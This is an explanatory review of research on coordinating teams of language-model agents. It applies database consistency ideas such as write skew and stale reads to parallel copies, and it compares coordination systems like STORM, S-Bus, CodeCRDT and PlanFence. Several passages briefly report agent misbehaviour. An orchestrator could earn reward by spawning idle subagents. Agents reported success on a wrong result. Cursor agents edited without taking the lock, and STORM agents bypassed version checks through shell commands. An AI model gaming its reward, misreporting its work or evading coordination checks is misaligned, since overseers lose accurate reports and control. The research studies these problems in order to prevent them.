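*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, giving every arrangement the same total budget for reasoning. It reports that independent agents multiply errors by 17.2, while an orchestrator limits this to 4.4. The agents in an independent team worked alone, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator checked the agents' outputs before combining them.

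Neither figure is a count of wrong answers. Kim and colleagues define the factor as the extra work that coordination failures cause, which they estimate from the tokens in the records of the runs. A single agent has a factor of 1.0. They also define a second ratio for whole tasks,

A_task = E_team / E_single,

where E is the share of tasks that fail. On average, the single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and the independent team on 37.0%. The ratio is therefore 63.0 / 53.4, or about 1.18. The centralised team succeeded on 46.3%, which gives a ratio of about 1.01. The paper puts the task-level ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Independent agents can't have failed 17 times as many tasks, because the single agent already failed more than half of them.

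The factor is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work. Independent teams have by far the highest factor, yet they had no coordination failures in the paper's classification of errors, because they didn't coordinate. Each kind of team also gets one fixed value for all six benchmarks, so the factor's influence is hard to separate from that of other differences between the teams. The factor didn't significantly predict success by itself in the paper's statistical model.

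In the study, whether a team helped depended on the task. A centralised team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations separately. On a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the independent team scored 70% lower. A single agent could make an item by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A team split these steps among different agents and used much of its budget on messages.

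Kim and colleagues also suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Later results from Li and colleagues don't follow this rule closely. With subagents, Claude Code lost 16 points on RepoZero, where it had started below 45%, and gained almost eight on NL2Repo, where it had started well above 45%.

### Will training agents to work together remove the problem?

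Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will stop writing fixed roles for subagents by hand. Models once reasoned better if a prompt told them to think step by step, but later training made the prompt unnecessary. Epoch AI expects the same to happen with teamwork. Given enough computing power and trial and error, models would learn how many copies to start, how to divide a job and how to avoid "stepping on each other's toes".

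In its forecast, Epoch AI cautioned that teams use more tokens, and it expected large gains only on jobs that split into parts with little shared context. It believed that most economically valuable tasks can be split this way, but called the exact share an open question. That share matters a lot for drift, which arises mainly where the parts do share context.

Training of this kind arrived within six months. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot's Kimi team, describes an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The reward was

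r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

The first term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, since it otherwise tended to do everything itself. The orchestrator could collect that reward by starting subagents with nothing useful to do, so the middle term rewards subtasks that the subagents finish. The last term scores the final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so only the final result counts at the end.

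Training also limited the number of "critical steps", which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each batch. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, and they take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the batch counts as 31 critical steps. Starting a fourth subagent lowers that count only if it shortens the slowest subagent's work.

The trained swarm raised Kimi K2.5's score from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, and from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch, which involves collecting many separate facts. The parts of these tasks depend little on each other, and *Kimi K2.5* describes the subtasks as "semantically isolated". No term in the reward directly measures whether the parts fit together. The score for the final result could measure this indirectly, but only if the training tasks had parts that could conflict, and the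 report's examples are mostly searches, document analysis and downloads. The subagents' weights stayed fixed, so only the orchestrator learned anything about coordination.

Starting more subagents also doesn't ensure good coordination. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

The results on code are less encouraging. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page, Moonshot uses the same training method for the swarm it now offers with Kimi K3. In the study by Li and colleagues, Kimi Code ran K3, and adding subagents lowered its score on NL2Repo and did not change the number of LoopsBench tasks it solved. Kimi Code also produced the mismatched python-fsutil library and the abandoned seqtk commands. Kimi Code's swarm feature probably relies on the same training. If so, that training had not taught the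 orchestrator to specify interfaces reliably or to plan around a deadline.

Training does improve teamwork in smaller experiments. *CoRe-Code* (2026) trained a planner to write plans for other agents that produce code, and the measured benefit of collaboration rose steadily in all three models tested. These models were small, and the planner did its work before the other agents started, so it never had to keep up with their changes.

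Models have also improved between generations, as Sonnet 5's code sharing shows. Anthropic doesn't say whether specific training produced the improvement, and it concludes that coordination doesn't arise naturally from greater intelligence. In November 2026, Mediratta and colleagues still found a wide gap between a single Opus 4.8 agent and pairs of agents unaware of each other.

Better training alone can't close a gap like that, because neither agent had any way to learn what the other needed. Training could teach an orchestrator to put more of its decisions into each brief, and teach copies to report choices that affect others and to read messages before editing. It might also strengthen the defaults that copies share. But a copy can't learn from training which conventions a sibling has found in other files. None of these studies trained parallel copies on interlocking code and then compared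 them with a single copy, which would test the forecast directly.

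## Which consistency problems of distributed systems do the copies share?

A copy can't learn from its training what the other copies are changing right now, and computers in a network have the same problem. A distributed system is a group of machines that each have their own memory and coordinate by sending messages. No machine has a current view of the whole system, and its information about the others may already be out of date. Engineers have spent decades defining the errors this causes and working out which designs prevent them.

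Mieczkowski and colleagues argue that much of this work applies to teams of language models, because the two share four properties:

- Independence: each agent or machine works from its own local information.
- Communication: they coordinate by sending messages.
- Concurrency: several of them work at the same time.
- Fallibility: any of them can stall or produce a wrong result.

### The vocabulary of consistency

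Many of the terms come from databases, where several programs may read and change the same records at once. A transaction is a group of reads and writes treated as one unit, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. When a transaction commits, its changes become permanent and visible to other transactions.

A stale read returns an old value although a newer one exists. A program can also read the current value and keep relying on it after someone changes it. That can cause a lost update. In *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995) give an example in which two transactions both read a value of 100. One adds 20 and stores 120. The other adds 30 to the 100 it read earlier and stores 130. The result should be 150, but the second write has overwritten the first. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan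 (2026) reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

Transactions are serialisable if running them one at a time, in some order, could have produced the same combined result. This is useful because, as Ports and Grittner (2012) explain in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL*, transactions that each do the right thing when run alone will also do so in any mix. Parallel copies have no such guarantee, which is why their pieces can fail when combined even if each piece passes on its own.

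Many databases offer a weaker and often faster guarantee called snapshot isolation. Each transaction reads from a snapshot, a fixed view of the data from when the transaction began. If two overlapping transactions change the same item, the database accepts the first to commit and cancels the other. This prevents lost updates but allows write skew, in which two transactions change different items and together break a rule that neither would break alone.

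Ports and Grittner give the example of a hospital that needs at least one doctor on call. Alice and Bob are both on call. Two transactions each check that at least two doctors are on call, and then one removes Alice and the other removes Bob. If the transactions ran in sequence, the later one would find only one doctor and stop. With snapshot isolation, both find two doctors and commit, leaving nobody on call. The database reports no conflict because the transactions changed different records.

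No sequence could produce this result. Neither the transaction that removed Alice nor the one that removed Bob saw the other's removal, so each would have to come before the other.

In systems that store the same data on several machines, eventual consistency means that the machines will all hold the same data some time after updates stop, although they may differ until then. Consensus is a procedure by which the machines agree on a single value, such as the next entry in a shared log, even if some of them fail or messages arrive late.

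### Branches as snapshots

Copies that work on separate Git branches behave much like transactions under snapshot isolation.

| Database | Copies using Git |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | The version from which a branch starts |
| Transaction | One copy's work on its branch |
| Commit | Merging the branch into the shared version |
| Two transactions change the same item, and the database cancels one | Two branches change the same lines, and Git reports a conflict |
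| Write skew | A clean merge breaks a shared rule |

Justin Jaffray, in the newsletter *NULL BITMAP*, calls write skew and its Git equivalent "exactly the same concept".

Suppose a program checks every email address twice, once in the sign-up form and once in the storage code. At least one check has to remain. An orchestrator asks one copy to simplify the form and another to simplify the storage code.

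| Step | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Sees both checks | Sees both checks |
| 2. Write | Deletes the form's check as redundant | Deletes the storage code's check as redundant |

The branches merge without conflicts, but the merged program accepts any address. A test that submits an invalid address passes on each branch and fails on the merged code. If the copies had worked in sequence, the later one would have found only one check and had good reason to keep it. The stale price in the earlier cache example arose the same way: one copy relied on the old set of update functions, and the other relied on the absence of a cache.

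*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure on a live cluster, a group of machines running online services. A faulty update had left three services on a bad software version. One agent had to find and repair every affected service. The other had to create a trial version of one of these services, geo, using whatever software geo was running.

The repair agent listed the services at the start. The other agent read geo's software version after 4.5 seconds and created the trial service at 6.1 seconds. At 8.2 seconds the repair agent fixed the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the trial service still had the bad software. If either agent had finished before the other began, the trial service would have ended up with the good version. The repair agent's final check listed the new service, but the agent judged it outside its task.

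Lyu and colleagues compare separate branches to a weaker database guarantee, "read committed", which only ensures that a transaction never reads another's unfinished changes. Snapshot isolation seems the closer match when each copy has its own worktree, because the files it reads don't change while it works and Git reports overlapping edits. Read committed fits better if a copy fetches its siblings' changes halfway through. Its files are then updated, but its context still contains the old text. Copies that edit one shared folder may have neither guarantee.

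These failures are silent because Git, like snapshot isolation, checks for conflicting writes but ignores reads. Ports and Grittner added read tracking to the PostgreSQL database, and in their tests it reduced performance by less than 7% relative to snapshot isolation. They wanted it partly because snapshot isolation's errors usually appear as silent data corruption, which people often discover much later and can't easily reproduce.

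Even so, some modern databases allow write skew. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes a database that offers only snapshot isolation, so transactions fail only when they write the same data. Its engineers help customers arrange their data so that two transactions could break a business rule only by writing the same item, which the database can detect as a conflict.

### Amdahl's law and teams of one to five

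Distributed-systems theory also predicts how much time a team can save. Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a job that must run in sequence limits the gain from extra processors. If p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and s is the number of workers, the greatest possible speedup is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If half the work can be done in parallel and there are five workers, the speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 1.7. Even an unlimited number of workers couldn't make the job more than twice as fast.

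Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this prediction on teams of one to five agents running the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team wrote 20 small functions for a maths library, a data analysis or a drawing program. The researchers varied how many functions formed a chain, each depending on the one before.

| Task | Functions in the chain | Independent functions | Parallel share (p) | Greatest speedup with five agents |
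|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

When a program assigned the functions in advance, the speedups followed the predicted order, with highly parallel tasks gaining the most and highly serial tasks the least. On the serial tasks, teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent on average and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

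Teams that chose their own functions had a median speedup of 0.88, which is slower than one agent, compared with 1.36 for pre-assigned teams. They also had a median of 19 failed tests during the work, compared with 4. Agents edited the same file at once, replaced files that others had written, or tried to write a function before the one it depended on existed. Part of the slowdown came from messages. Five agents who all talk to each other have ten possible channels, while a leader with four helpers needs only four.

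The one advantage of self-organising teams was that an agent that finished early could take over unclaimed work. This cut the typical delay caused by the slowest agent to 1.42 seconds, compared with 2.64 seconds in pre-assigned teams.

The comparison may understate the disadvantage of self-organisation. The researchers repeated runs that reached the time limit, and all 91 repeats involved self-organising teams. But the pre-assigned teams got a sound division of work from a program that already knew every dependency. A model acting as orchestrator has to work out the dependencies itself, so the result doesn't show that it would do as well.

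The experiment also left little room for assumption drift, because each function had its own file and a detailed specification, including its inputs and expected behaviour. Drift still appeared in one Gemini run, where three agents claimed the same number-formatting function. One announced that it would round to two decimal places, and another said it would round to three.

Amdahl's law describes a limit on speed and does not cover whether the pieces fit together. The two problems are connected because a copy can avoid waiting for another copy's function by guessing what it will look like, and the time this saves depends on whether the guess is right.

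### A consistency model for agents' memory

Agents often share notes, plans and records as well as code. Computer designers use consistency models to specify when one processor's changes to shared memory become visible to the others, and in what order. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, argue that agents' memory has no such model, so nobody can say precisely when a shared memory has behaved wrongly.

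According to Yu and colleagues, a definition would need rules for when an agent's changes become visible to others and in what order, and rules for what an agent should do when it reads conflicting or outdated records. Both sets of rules are harder to write for agents than for processors, which read and write well-defined values. An agent may store a plan, a piece of evidence or the output of a tool, and it rarely records which other entries it relied on. Two changes can also contradict each other in meaning even when they affect different items. The paper takes a position and reports no experiments, but it describes the problem specifically enough for later work to address.

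Khan gave a partial answer three months later. In Khan's model, an agent reads some shared values, spends seconds or minutes generating a response, and then writes its result. Databases usually keep the gap between reading and writing short, but an agent has to run a language model in between. Khan defined four possible errors and arranged them in a hierarchy where each level rules out one more error than the level below it.

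| Level | Error newly excluded | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | |
| L1 | Stale generation | A value changes while an agent is still writing a response based on it |
| L2 | Causal cascade | An agent's result survives although the system has cancelled the work it was based on |
| L3 | Tool-effect reordering | Actions take effect in a different order from the one the agent chose |
| L4 | Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a tool that disappears before the agent calls it |

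A fifth error, split view, occurs when two machines that should hold the same data give different answers. Khan treats it separately because the main model has only one shared store.

Khan illustrates stale generation with a constructed travel booking. A flight agent reads the date 14 June at time 0. While it drafts the reservation, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent at time 1. The flight agent submits its booking for 14 June at time 2. Formally, agent i has made this error if

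read time of i < write time of j < write time of i,

where j is a different agent that changed something i had read, and the new value differs from the one i read. Here 0 < 1 < 2, and the dates differ.

A snapshot doesn't prevent this, because 14 June was the correct date when the flight agent read it. A system at L1 must also ensure that the values behind a result are still current when the agent commits it. This requirement is stricter than serialisability. A fully serialisable database could allow the mismatch, because the result is the same as if the flight agent had booked first and the user had then changed the date. To prevent the mismatch, the system would need a further rule that changing the date also changes the booking.

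"Machine-checked" means software verified the logic. Khan used one tool to find example sequences that produce each error, and another to prove that particular designs prevent it. Khan concedes that the hierarchy is mathematically trivial, since it adds one error at a time in one of 24 possible orders. The substantial contribution is the proofs that working designs can reach each level. Khan tested designs up to L2 with live language models, but the two highest levels mainly with simulated actions.

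How often stale generation occurs depends on the architecture. It appeared in 90 of 100 GPT-4o sessions in which a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, and in none of 500 sessions in five setups without shared, changeable data. Khan also found none in 600 existing records of agent systems. But Khan's software could parse fewer than half of the available records, and few of those contained the shared data that the error requires.

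Stale generation also didn't always change the outcome. In cases where an agent had read an empty entry that another agent later filled in, Khan reran the first agent with the filled entry. A reviewer reached a different decision in all 43 cases and an engineer in 18 of 33, but an editor that wrote its own text reached the same decision in all 100. Counting stale values can therefore greatly overstate the harm.

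### Where the analogy fails

A database can detect stale information by giving each item a version number. If a copy read version 3 of a file and the file is now at version 4, the copy may be relying on something that has changed. But version numbers can't track the many assumptions that copies never write to shared storage. For example, two copies may read the same version of a file but interpret a time limit in different units.

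Even for stored items, it is hard to know what a copy relied on. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes Khan's other system, whose server records which shared items each agent requests. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, the server had recorded a request in the same step for only 26.1% of the items that agents reported using. Counting requests from earlier in the session raised this to 99.8%, but the agents had overstated what they used, and Khan puts the true coverage below 70%. Khan also says the system's guarantees don't cover contradictions in meaning.

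Serialisability also guarantees less for copies than for ordinary transactions. It ensures a correct result only if each transaction is correct when it runs alone. Copies that take turns are already serial, yet in experiments by Mediratta and colleagues the later copy sometimes deleted the earlier one's work. Working in sequence prevents write skew, but the later copy still has to understand and preserve the earlier copy's work.

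Copies can also misinterpret each other's messages. Machines in a conventional distributed system exchange data in fixed formats, so the sender and receiver interpret each field the same way. Mieczkowski and colleagues point out that agents write to each other in natural language, which can be ambiguous. Two copies can therefore have different ideas of what they agreed, even when every message arrives on time.

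Engineers often keep several machines identical by giving each the same log of commands in the same order, an idea Leslie Lamport developed in the 1970s. This works if the machines are deterministic, meaning the same starting state and the same commands always produce the same result. Language models that sample their output don't meet this condition. Two copies can read the same log containing the instruction "choose an identifier format" and choose different formats.

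A shared log can still help if it records decisions instead of requests. If the log contains "identifiers are text", a copy only has to read and follow that entry instead of making the choice again. Khan's model assumes that what an agent read determines its response, but the proofs about stale values hold without that assumption. Randomness matters when working out what a stale value changed, because the agent might have written something different even after reading the same stale value, or the same thing after reading the newer one.

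Eventual consistency also doesn't guarantee that the copies' work is compatible. After a merge, every copy can fetch exactly the same files, so the storage is fully consistent, but those files may still contain one function that returns text and another that expects a number from it.

Consensus procedures ensure that working machines settle on the same value and that some machine proposed it, but they don't ensure that the value is right. Voting can correct occasional mistakes, but only if the voters don't all make the same ones. If each of five copies misreads a request 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority misreads it about 6% of the time. If they all misread the same requests, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single copy.

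Copies of one model often make similar errors, so majority voting barely raised accuracy in Mehta's experiment. Consensus is well suited to choices such as a date format, where any answer works as long as every copy uses it. It can't establish what a user meant by an ambiguous request.

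## Can locks, versioning and change notices keep the copies consistent?

Engineers often try to keep copies consistent with tools from distributed systems that are simpler than voting, which they rarely use to settle details such as a date format. Some of these tools keep two copies from taking the same task, and others warn a copy that a file it has read is out of date. Each tool prevents some mismatches, but none checks whether two finished pieces fit together.

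### Claiming a task

A copy claims a task by creating a marker that only one copy can create. In Carlini's compiler project at Anthropic, the marker was a file in a shared folder, such as "parse_if_statement.txt". If two copies add the same file, Git accepts the first upload and refuses the second, and the slower copy sees that the task is taken when it fetches the latest version. In a lecture from UT Austin, the marker is a folder, because the command that creates a folder fails if it already exists. Any marker works if claiming is atomic, meaning no other copy can act between checking that the task is free and claiming it.

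A claim guarantees that two copies won't do the same named task. It doesn't help if they give one job two names, as when one copy claims "boot_crash" and another claims "kernel_panic" for the same bug. It also doesn't ensure that the results of two different tasks are compatible.

Claims work less well when copies need the same thing repeatedly and have to give it back. Cursor had agents lock a shared coordination file before updating it. Some agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it or failed while holding it, and others changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents got through about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor later reported that more prompting didn't help and that agents rarely used a tool for waiting on each other's work.

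### A task list that the copies update

*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) turns the list of claims into a shared plan called LATTE. A lead agent divides the job into subtasks and records which ones depend on others. Any free worker can claim a subtask once the subtasks it depends on are done. Workers also propose new subtasks as they learn more. In a data analysis, for instance, one worker prepares the data, sees what it contains and proposes several analyses that others can run in parallel. The lead can order extra checks or take a stalled subtask away from a worker.

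The researchers compared LATTE with other ways of organising teams of five agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The teams analysed a dataset, debugged one library and extended another. The researchers ran each combination of model, task and design ten times.

| Average per trial | LATTE | Leader with workers | Equal peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites of another agent's earlier work | 4.3 | 22.8 | 35.4 |
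| Two agents writing to one function at once | 1.0 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| Messages | 20.4 | 31.4 | 34.8 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 74% |

LATTE's agents also finished assigned subtasks faster, in 39 seconds on average, compared with 76 seconds in teams that couldn't change the plan once work had begun. At the 95th percentile, the times were 130 and 294 seconds. The lead took back a stalled subtask in 36% of trials.

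The gain in accuracy over equal peers could be chance, and the experiment had no single-copy baseline. The result for the library extension is more relevant to drift, because that task had interdependent modules and a final integration step. LATTE scored 40% there, the same as the teams with a fixed plan. We can't tell from the scores how many of the failures were mismatches. But a LATTE worker receives only its own subtask and the ones directly before it, so two workers running in parallel can still pick different formats without detecting the mismatch.

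### Separate working directories

Two copies working on different tasks may still need to edit the same file. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, gave each agent its own Git worktree. A manager agent first got the project to run, adding empty versions of missing functions where necessary, and committed these changes so that every branch started from the same point. It also told the agents not to commit changes to certain shared files. When an agent finished, the manager merged its branch. If Git reported a conflict, the agent whose commit had caused it had to resolve it.

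Separate directories protect each copy's unfinished work, but they also hide its choices from the other copies until the merge. By then, the other copies may have built a lot of work on different choices. The empty functions reduce this risk a little by fixing some names and inputs in advance, but other mismatches can still merge without a conflict.

### A document that always converges

In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), agents write into one shared document instead of separate files. The document is a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a format some collaborative editors use. Each inserted character has its own identifier, and every machine sorts the characters by the same rule, so all the machines end up with the same text whatever order the edits arrive in. If two agents insert a line at the same place, both lines stay.

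In CodeCRDT, one agent first writes an outline of the program with a marked gap for each missing part. The other agents then fill the gaps, watching the document as it changes so that they can skip finished parts and match each other's names. An agent claims a gap in four steps:

1. It looks for a gap that nobody has claimed.
2. It writes its own name next to the gap.
3. It waits 50 milliseconds for other agents' updates to arrive.
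4. It reads the name again, and starts work only if the name is still its own.

If two agents claim the same task at once by writing their names on it, a fixed rule decides which name survives. Each agent waits before checking the name, and the loser moves on. Pugachev proves that only one agent can win, but the proof applies only once the updates have arrived. According to one set of figures in the paper, the median update takes 50 milliseconds and the slowest 5% take at least 200. If an update arrives after the wait is over, the losing agent still finds its own name and both agents start the task.

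In 600 trials, Pugachev had Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents build six small web applications, such as a tic-tac-toe game and a dashboard. They built each one 50 times in parallel and 50 times sequentially. Parallel agents were 21.1% faster on tic-tac-toe but 39.4% slower on a program that animates algorithms, and 13.1% slower overall. On the three applications where they were slower, they also wrote 82% to 189% more code. Pugachev argues that the coordination itself was efficient, because parallel agents took less time per character on five of the six applications. The dashboard still took longer to build in parallel, however. The same model judged the code and rated the parallel versions 7.7% lower for quality but 25% higher for performance.

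The text converged in every trial, but some of the code still had semantic conflicts, such as duplicate declarations or mismatched types. After inspecting 60 of the 600 runs, Pugachev estimates that 5% to 10% had such conflicts. The paper also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These figures can't all measure the same thing, because the overall rate can't be lower than the rates for both simple and complex tasks. CodeCRDT shows that some conflicts remain after the text converges, but it doesn't establish how many.

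### Checking versions before a write

Instead of locking a file, a system can let every copy work freely and check for trouble only when a copy tries to save. Database engineers call this optimistic concurrency control. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, built such a system, STORM, for agents that share one folder. Every file has a version number that goes up by one with each change. STORM records the version of each file that an agent reads, and accepts a write only if

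v_read(g) = v_current(g) for every file g that the agent has read.

Suppose a copy has read version 3 of the settings file and version 5 of the login code, and is about to change the login code. If another copy then updates the settings to version 4, STORM rejects the first copy's change, even though no other copy has touched the login code. STORM sends the first copy a list of the changed files and the current text of the file it wanted to edit. It also briefly reserves that file for the first copy, so that two copies can't keep invalidating each other's work.

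STORM would have prevented the earlier failure in which two copies each deleted one of two email checks. Both copies had read the form and the storage code, so STORM would have rejected the second deletion.

The team tested STORM on 16 Python libraries whose function bodies had been removed but whose tests had been kept. The table gives the average share of tests passed per library.

| Model | One agent | Separate worktrees | STORM |
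|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM beat separate worktrees with all three models, but it beat the single agent only with Claude. If every test counts equally, STORM comes first with all three, because a few libraries have thousands of tests and a team covers more of them. The single agent was also limited to 100 steps, while a manager with four engineers could take up to 370 before any retries. The comparison with worktrees is fairer because those teams also had four engineers.

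STORM compares whole files, so two copies working on different functions in the same file block each other, and a file that everyone edits becomes a bottleneck. Agents can also bypass the check by changing files through shell commands, and STORM detects those changes only afterwards.

A more basic gap is that the check covers only files a copy has read. In the stale-price example, suppose worker A has read every function that changes prices and is writing the cache. Worker B now adds a bulk update in a new file. A never read that file, so no version number A relied on has changed. Both writes succeed, and the program can again return the old price. Database engineers call an addition like this a phantom, and Khan lists phantoms among the errors S-Bus permits.

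S-Bus applies the same kind of check to shared documents, using its log of what each agent has requested. In Khan's example, four agents work on a bug in Django, each with its own document, and all consult a description of the database. Two of them read version 3, which specifies PostgreSQL. Another agent then creates version 4, which specifies SQLite. Without a check, one of the two would write a database change and the other would write tests, both for the wrong database. S-Bus rejects both documents, and the agents read the new description and try again.

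The check stopped agents from saving changes based on outdated information, but it did not clearly improve their work. In a test on planning data pipelines, 590 of 639 saved changes were based on an outdated view when Khan switched the check off, and none of 638 were when it was on. In 600 trials where each agent had its own document, a language model judged the combined result coherent every time, with or without outdated information. In 180 trials where all the agents wrote to one document, every result contained contradictions with the check on, compared with 85.6% with it off. The rate was higher with the check because S-Bus kept every agent's contribution, while ordinary overwriting deleted some of the conflicting ones.

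Cursor also replaced its locks with version checks. They proved simpler and more robust, but Cursor reports that they "didn't eliminate confusion".

### Four states for one shared file

When versions are checked only at the moment of writing, a copy of the model may already have spent minutes working from outdated information. Processors have a similar problem because each keeps its own cached copy of shared memory. They solve it by marking a cached copy as invalid as soon as another processor changes the original. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes the same for agents, with a central service that tracks which of four states each agent's copy of a file is in. If agents A and B have both read a plan and A changes it, the service marks B's copy as invalid.

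| Step | A's copy | B's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Both have read the plan | Shared | Shared |
| A gets permission to edit | Exclusive | Invalid |
| A edits its own copy | Modified | Invalid |
| A saves the new version | Shared | Invalid |
| B needs the plan and fetches it again | Shared | Shared |

Only one agent can edit at a time, and B spends tokens on the plan again only if it needs it. Parakhin's aim is mainly to save tokens, compared with a system that sends every file to every agent at every step. If n agents take S steps and someone changes the file in a share V of those steps, the saving is at least

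1 − n/S − V.

With four agents, 40 steps and changes in 5% of them, that is 1 − 0.1 − 0.05, or 85%.

Parakhin's measured savings were higher, from 84% when files changed in half of the steps to 95% when they changed in 5%. These figures come from a simulation that counted tokens without running any language models. The baseline is also wasteful. Parakhin points out that many current agents already open a file only when they need it. These agents would therefore save much less.

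If an agent doesn't save within 30 seconds, the service takes back the agent's permission to edit, so that a crashed agent can't block the others. In tests on slow cloud machines, this sometimes threw away valid work because the model hadn't finished writing.

The comparison with processors doesn't hold for the Invalid state. A processor can't use a cached value marked invalid, but an agent that has read a file still has the old text in its context after the file is marked invalid.

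### Telling a copy that its information is out of date

*SyncMind* (2025) introduced SyncBench, an early benchmark for this situation. An agent starts with an outdated view of a codebase. It can inspect the current code, ask a collaborator for help or propose a solution, and each action uses up part of a limited budget. The benchmark measures whether the agent can bring its own view up to date.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, asked what the surrounding software could do instead. In their example, an agent reads that shipping is free for orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the minimum to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no, because the old minimum is still in its context.

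Their experiment used 40 questions that an agent could answer by reading several files. The researchers changed a fact in the files, let the agent read the false version, and then restored the true one. They compared doing nothing with three remedies. The first was a one-line alert that the file had changed. The second was a tool showing exactly what had changed, which the agent had to use before answering. The third was their own system, Concord, which edits the agent's context directly. It corrects small changes in place, but for large ones it removes the old text and makes the agent reread the file.

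| Correct answers out of 40 | No notice | Alert | List of changes | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

The alert helped mainly when it prompted the agent to reread a file. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it did so, and in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't. The notices in Xia and colleagues' experiments worked much better, but they described the new interface, and the agents had them before starting work. The list of changes was more reliable than the alert, but it used more tokens than Concord: 70% more with GLM 5.2 and more than twice as many with Claude.

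A perfect score on 40 questions doesn't mean that Concord would always work. A script made all the changes, and Concord could detect only edits made through its own tool. It also corrects only the text that the agent read. If the agent has already concluded that "this order doesn't qualify" and written that into a plan, Concord won't correct that conclusion.

### Plans that outlive their facts

Outdated conclusions are especially dangerous when one copy plans and another acts. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes a planner that reads version 3 of a customer's requirements and stores a plan to ship an order. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4. A second agent fetches the latest plan and the latest requirements but ships the order anyway, because the latest plan is still based on version 3.

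To detect this, a system has to compare three versions of each input: the one the plan used (F), the one the acting agent holds (C) and the current one (H). A check for fresh information compares only C with H, and it passes here because both are version 4. But the plan is sound only if F = H, and F is version 3.

The PlanFence system stores links from each plan to the exact versions of the inputs it was based on. Before an important action, it follows the links and requests the current version of each input from its owner. If an input has changed, the agent gets the new version and may replan once. If the inputs change again, PlanFence blocks the action.

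In 30 runs of the researchers' own workflows without any check, 15 agents took the wrong action from an old plan even though they had the revised requirement. In a second set of 30 runs, the researchers changed a requirement after the planning step. Agents that got refreshed information only after choosing an action followed the old plan every time, while PlanFence completed all 30 tasks correctly.

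Refreshing one agent earlier wasn't enough either. In another version, the acting agent got the new requirement before choosing, and it adapted correctly in 28 of 30 runs. None of these runs succeeded, because an auditor agent still had the old requirement and reversed the correct action.

In this experiment, S-Bus missed all 30 outdated plans because the agent that acted had never itself read the old requirement, so its reading log contained nothing out of date. When the researchers supplied the versions the planner had used, the same check caught all 30.

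PlanFence adds a fairly constant delay of 143 to 237 milliseconds per action. Announcing every change to every agent took 52 milliseconds per action when changes were rare and 1,196 milliseconds when there were about 16 changes per action. Announcements are therefore faster only if inputs seldom change. Rapid changes can also stop PlanFence from finishing. It blocked all 30 actions when a relevant input changed twice a second and replanning took two seconds.

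The application's own code has to supply the links. If a planner relied on something that nobody recorded, PlanFence won't detect when that changes.

### Why unrecorded choices escape

All these checks compare a record of what a copy read with a record of what is there now. They work well for stale information, because the change leaves a trace, but help less with information that only one copy has. Agents in a shared folder or document can find what other agents have written, but not a requirement that only the orchestrator has.

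Locks, versioning and change notices help least with open choices, such as the unit of a time limit, because two copies can choose differently even when neither relies on an old version. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a related pattern in STORM's failed runs. Every write STORM accepted had passed the version check, yet in nearly all of these runs it had accepted edits to the same file from different tasks, as well as edits outside a task's assigned files.

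Besides using version numbers, STORM required each agent to put a short comment above every block it changed, giving its name and the code's purpose, such as "validate numeric inputs before summing". Without this rule, Claude's average score fell from 82.5% to 70.9%. Separate worktrees scored 63.8%, so the comments accounted for about three-fifths of STORM's advantage over them. With only 16 libraries, chance may explain part of the drop, but the result suggests that writing down choices helped at least as much as checking for changed files.

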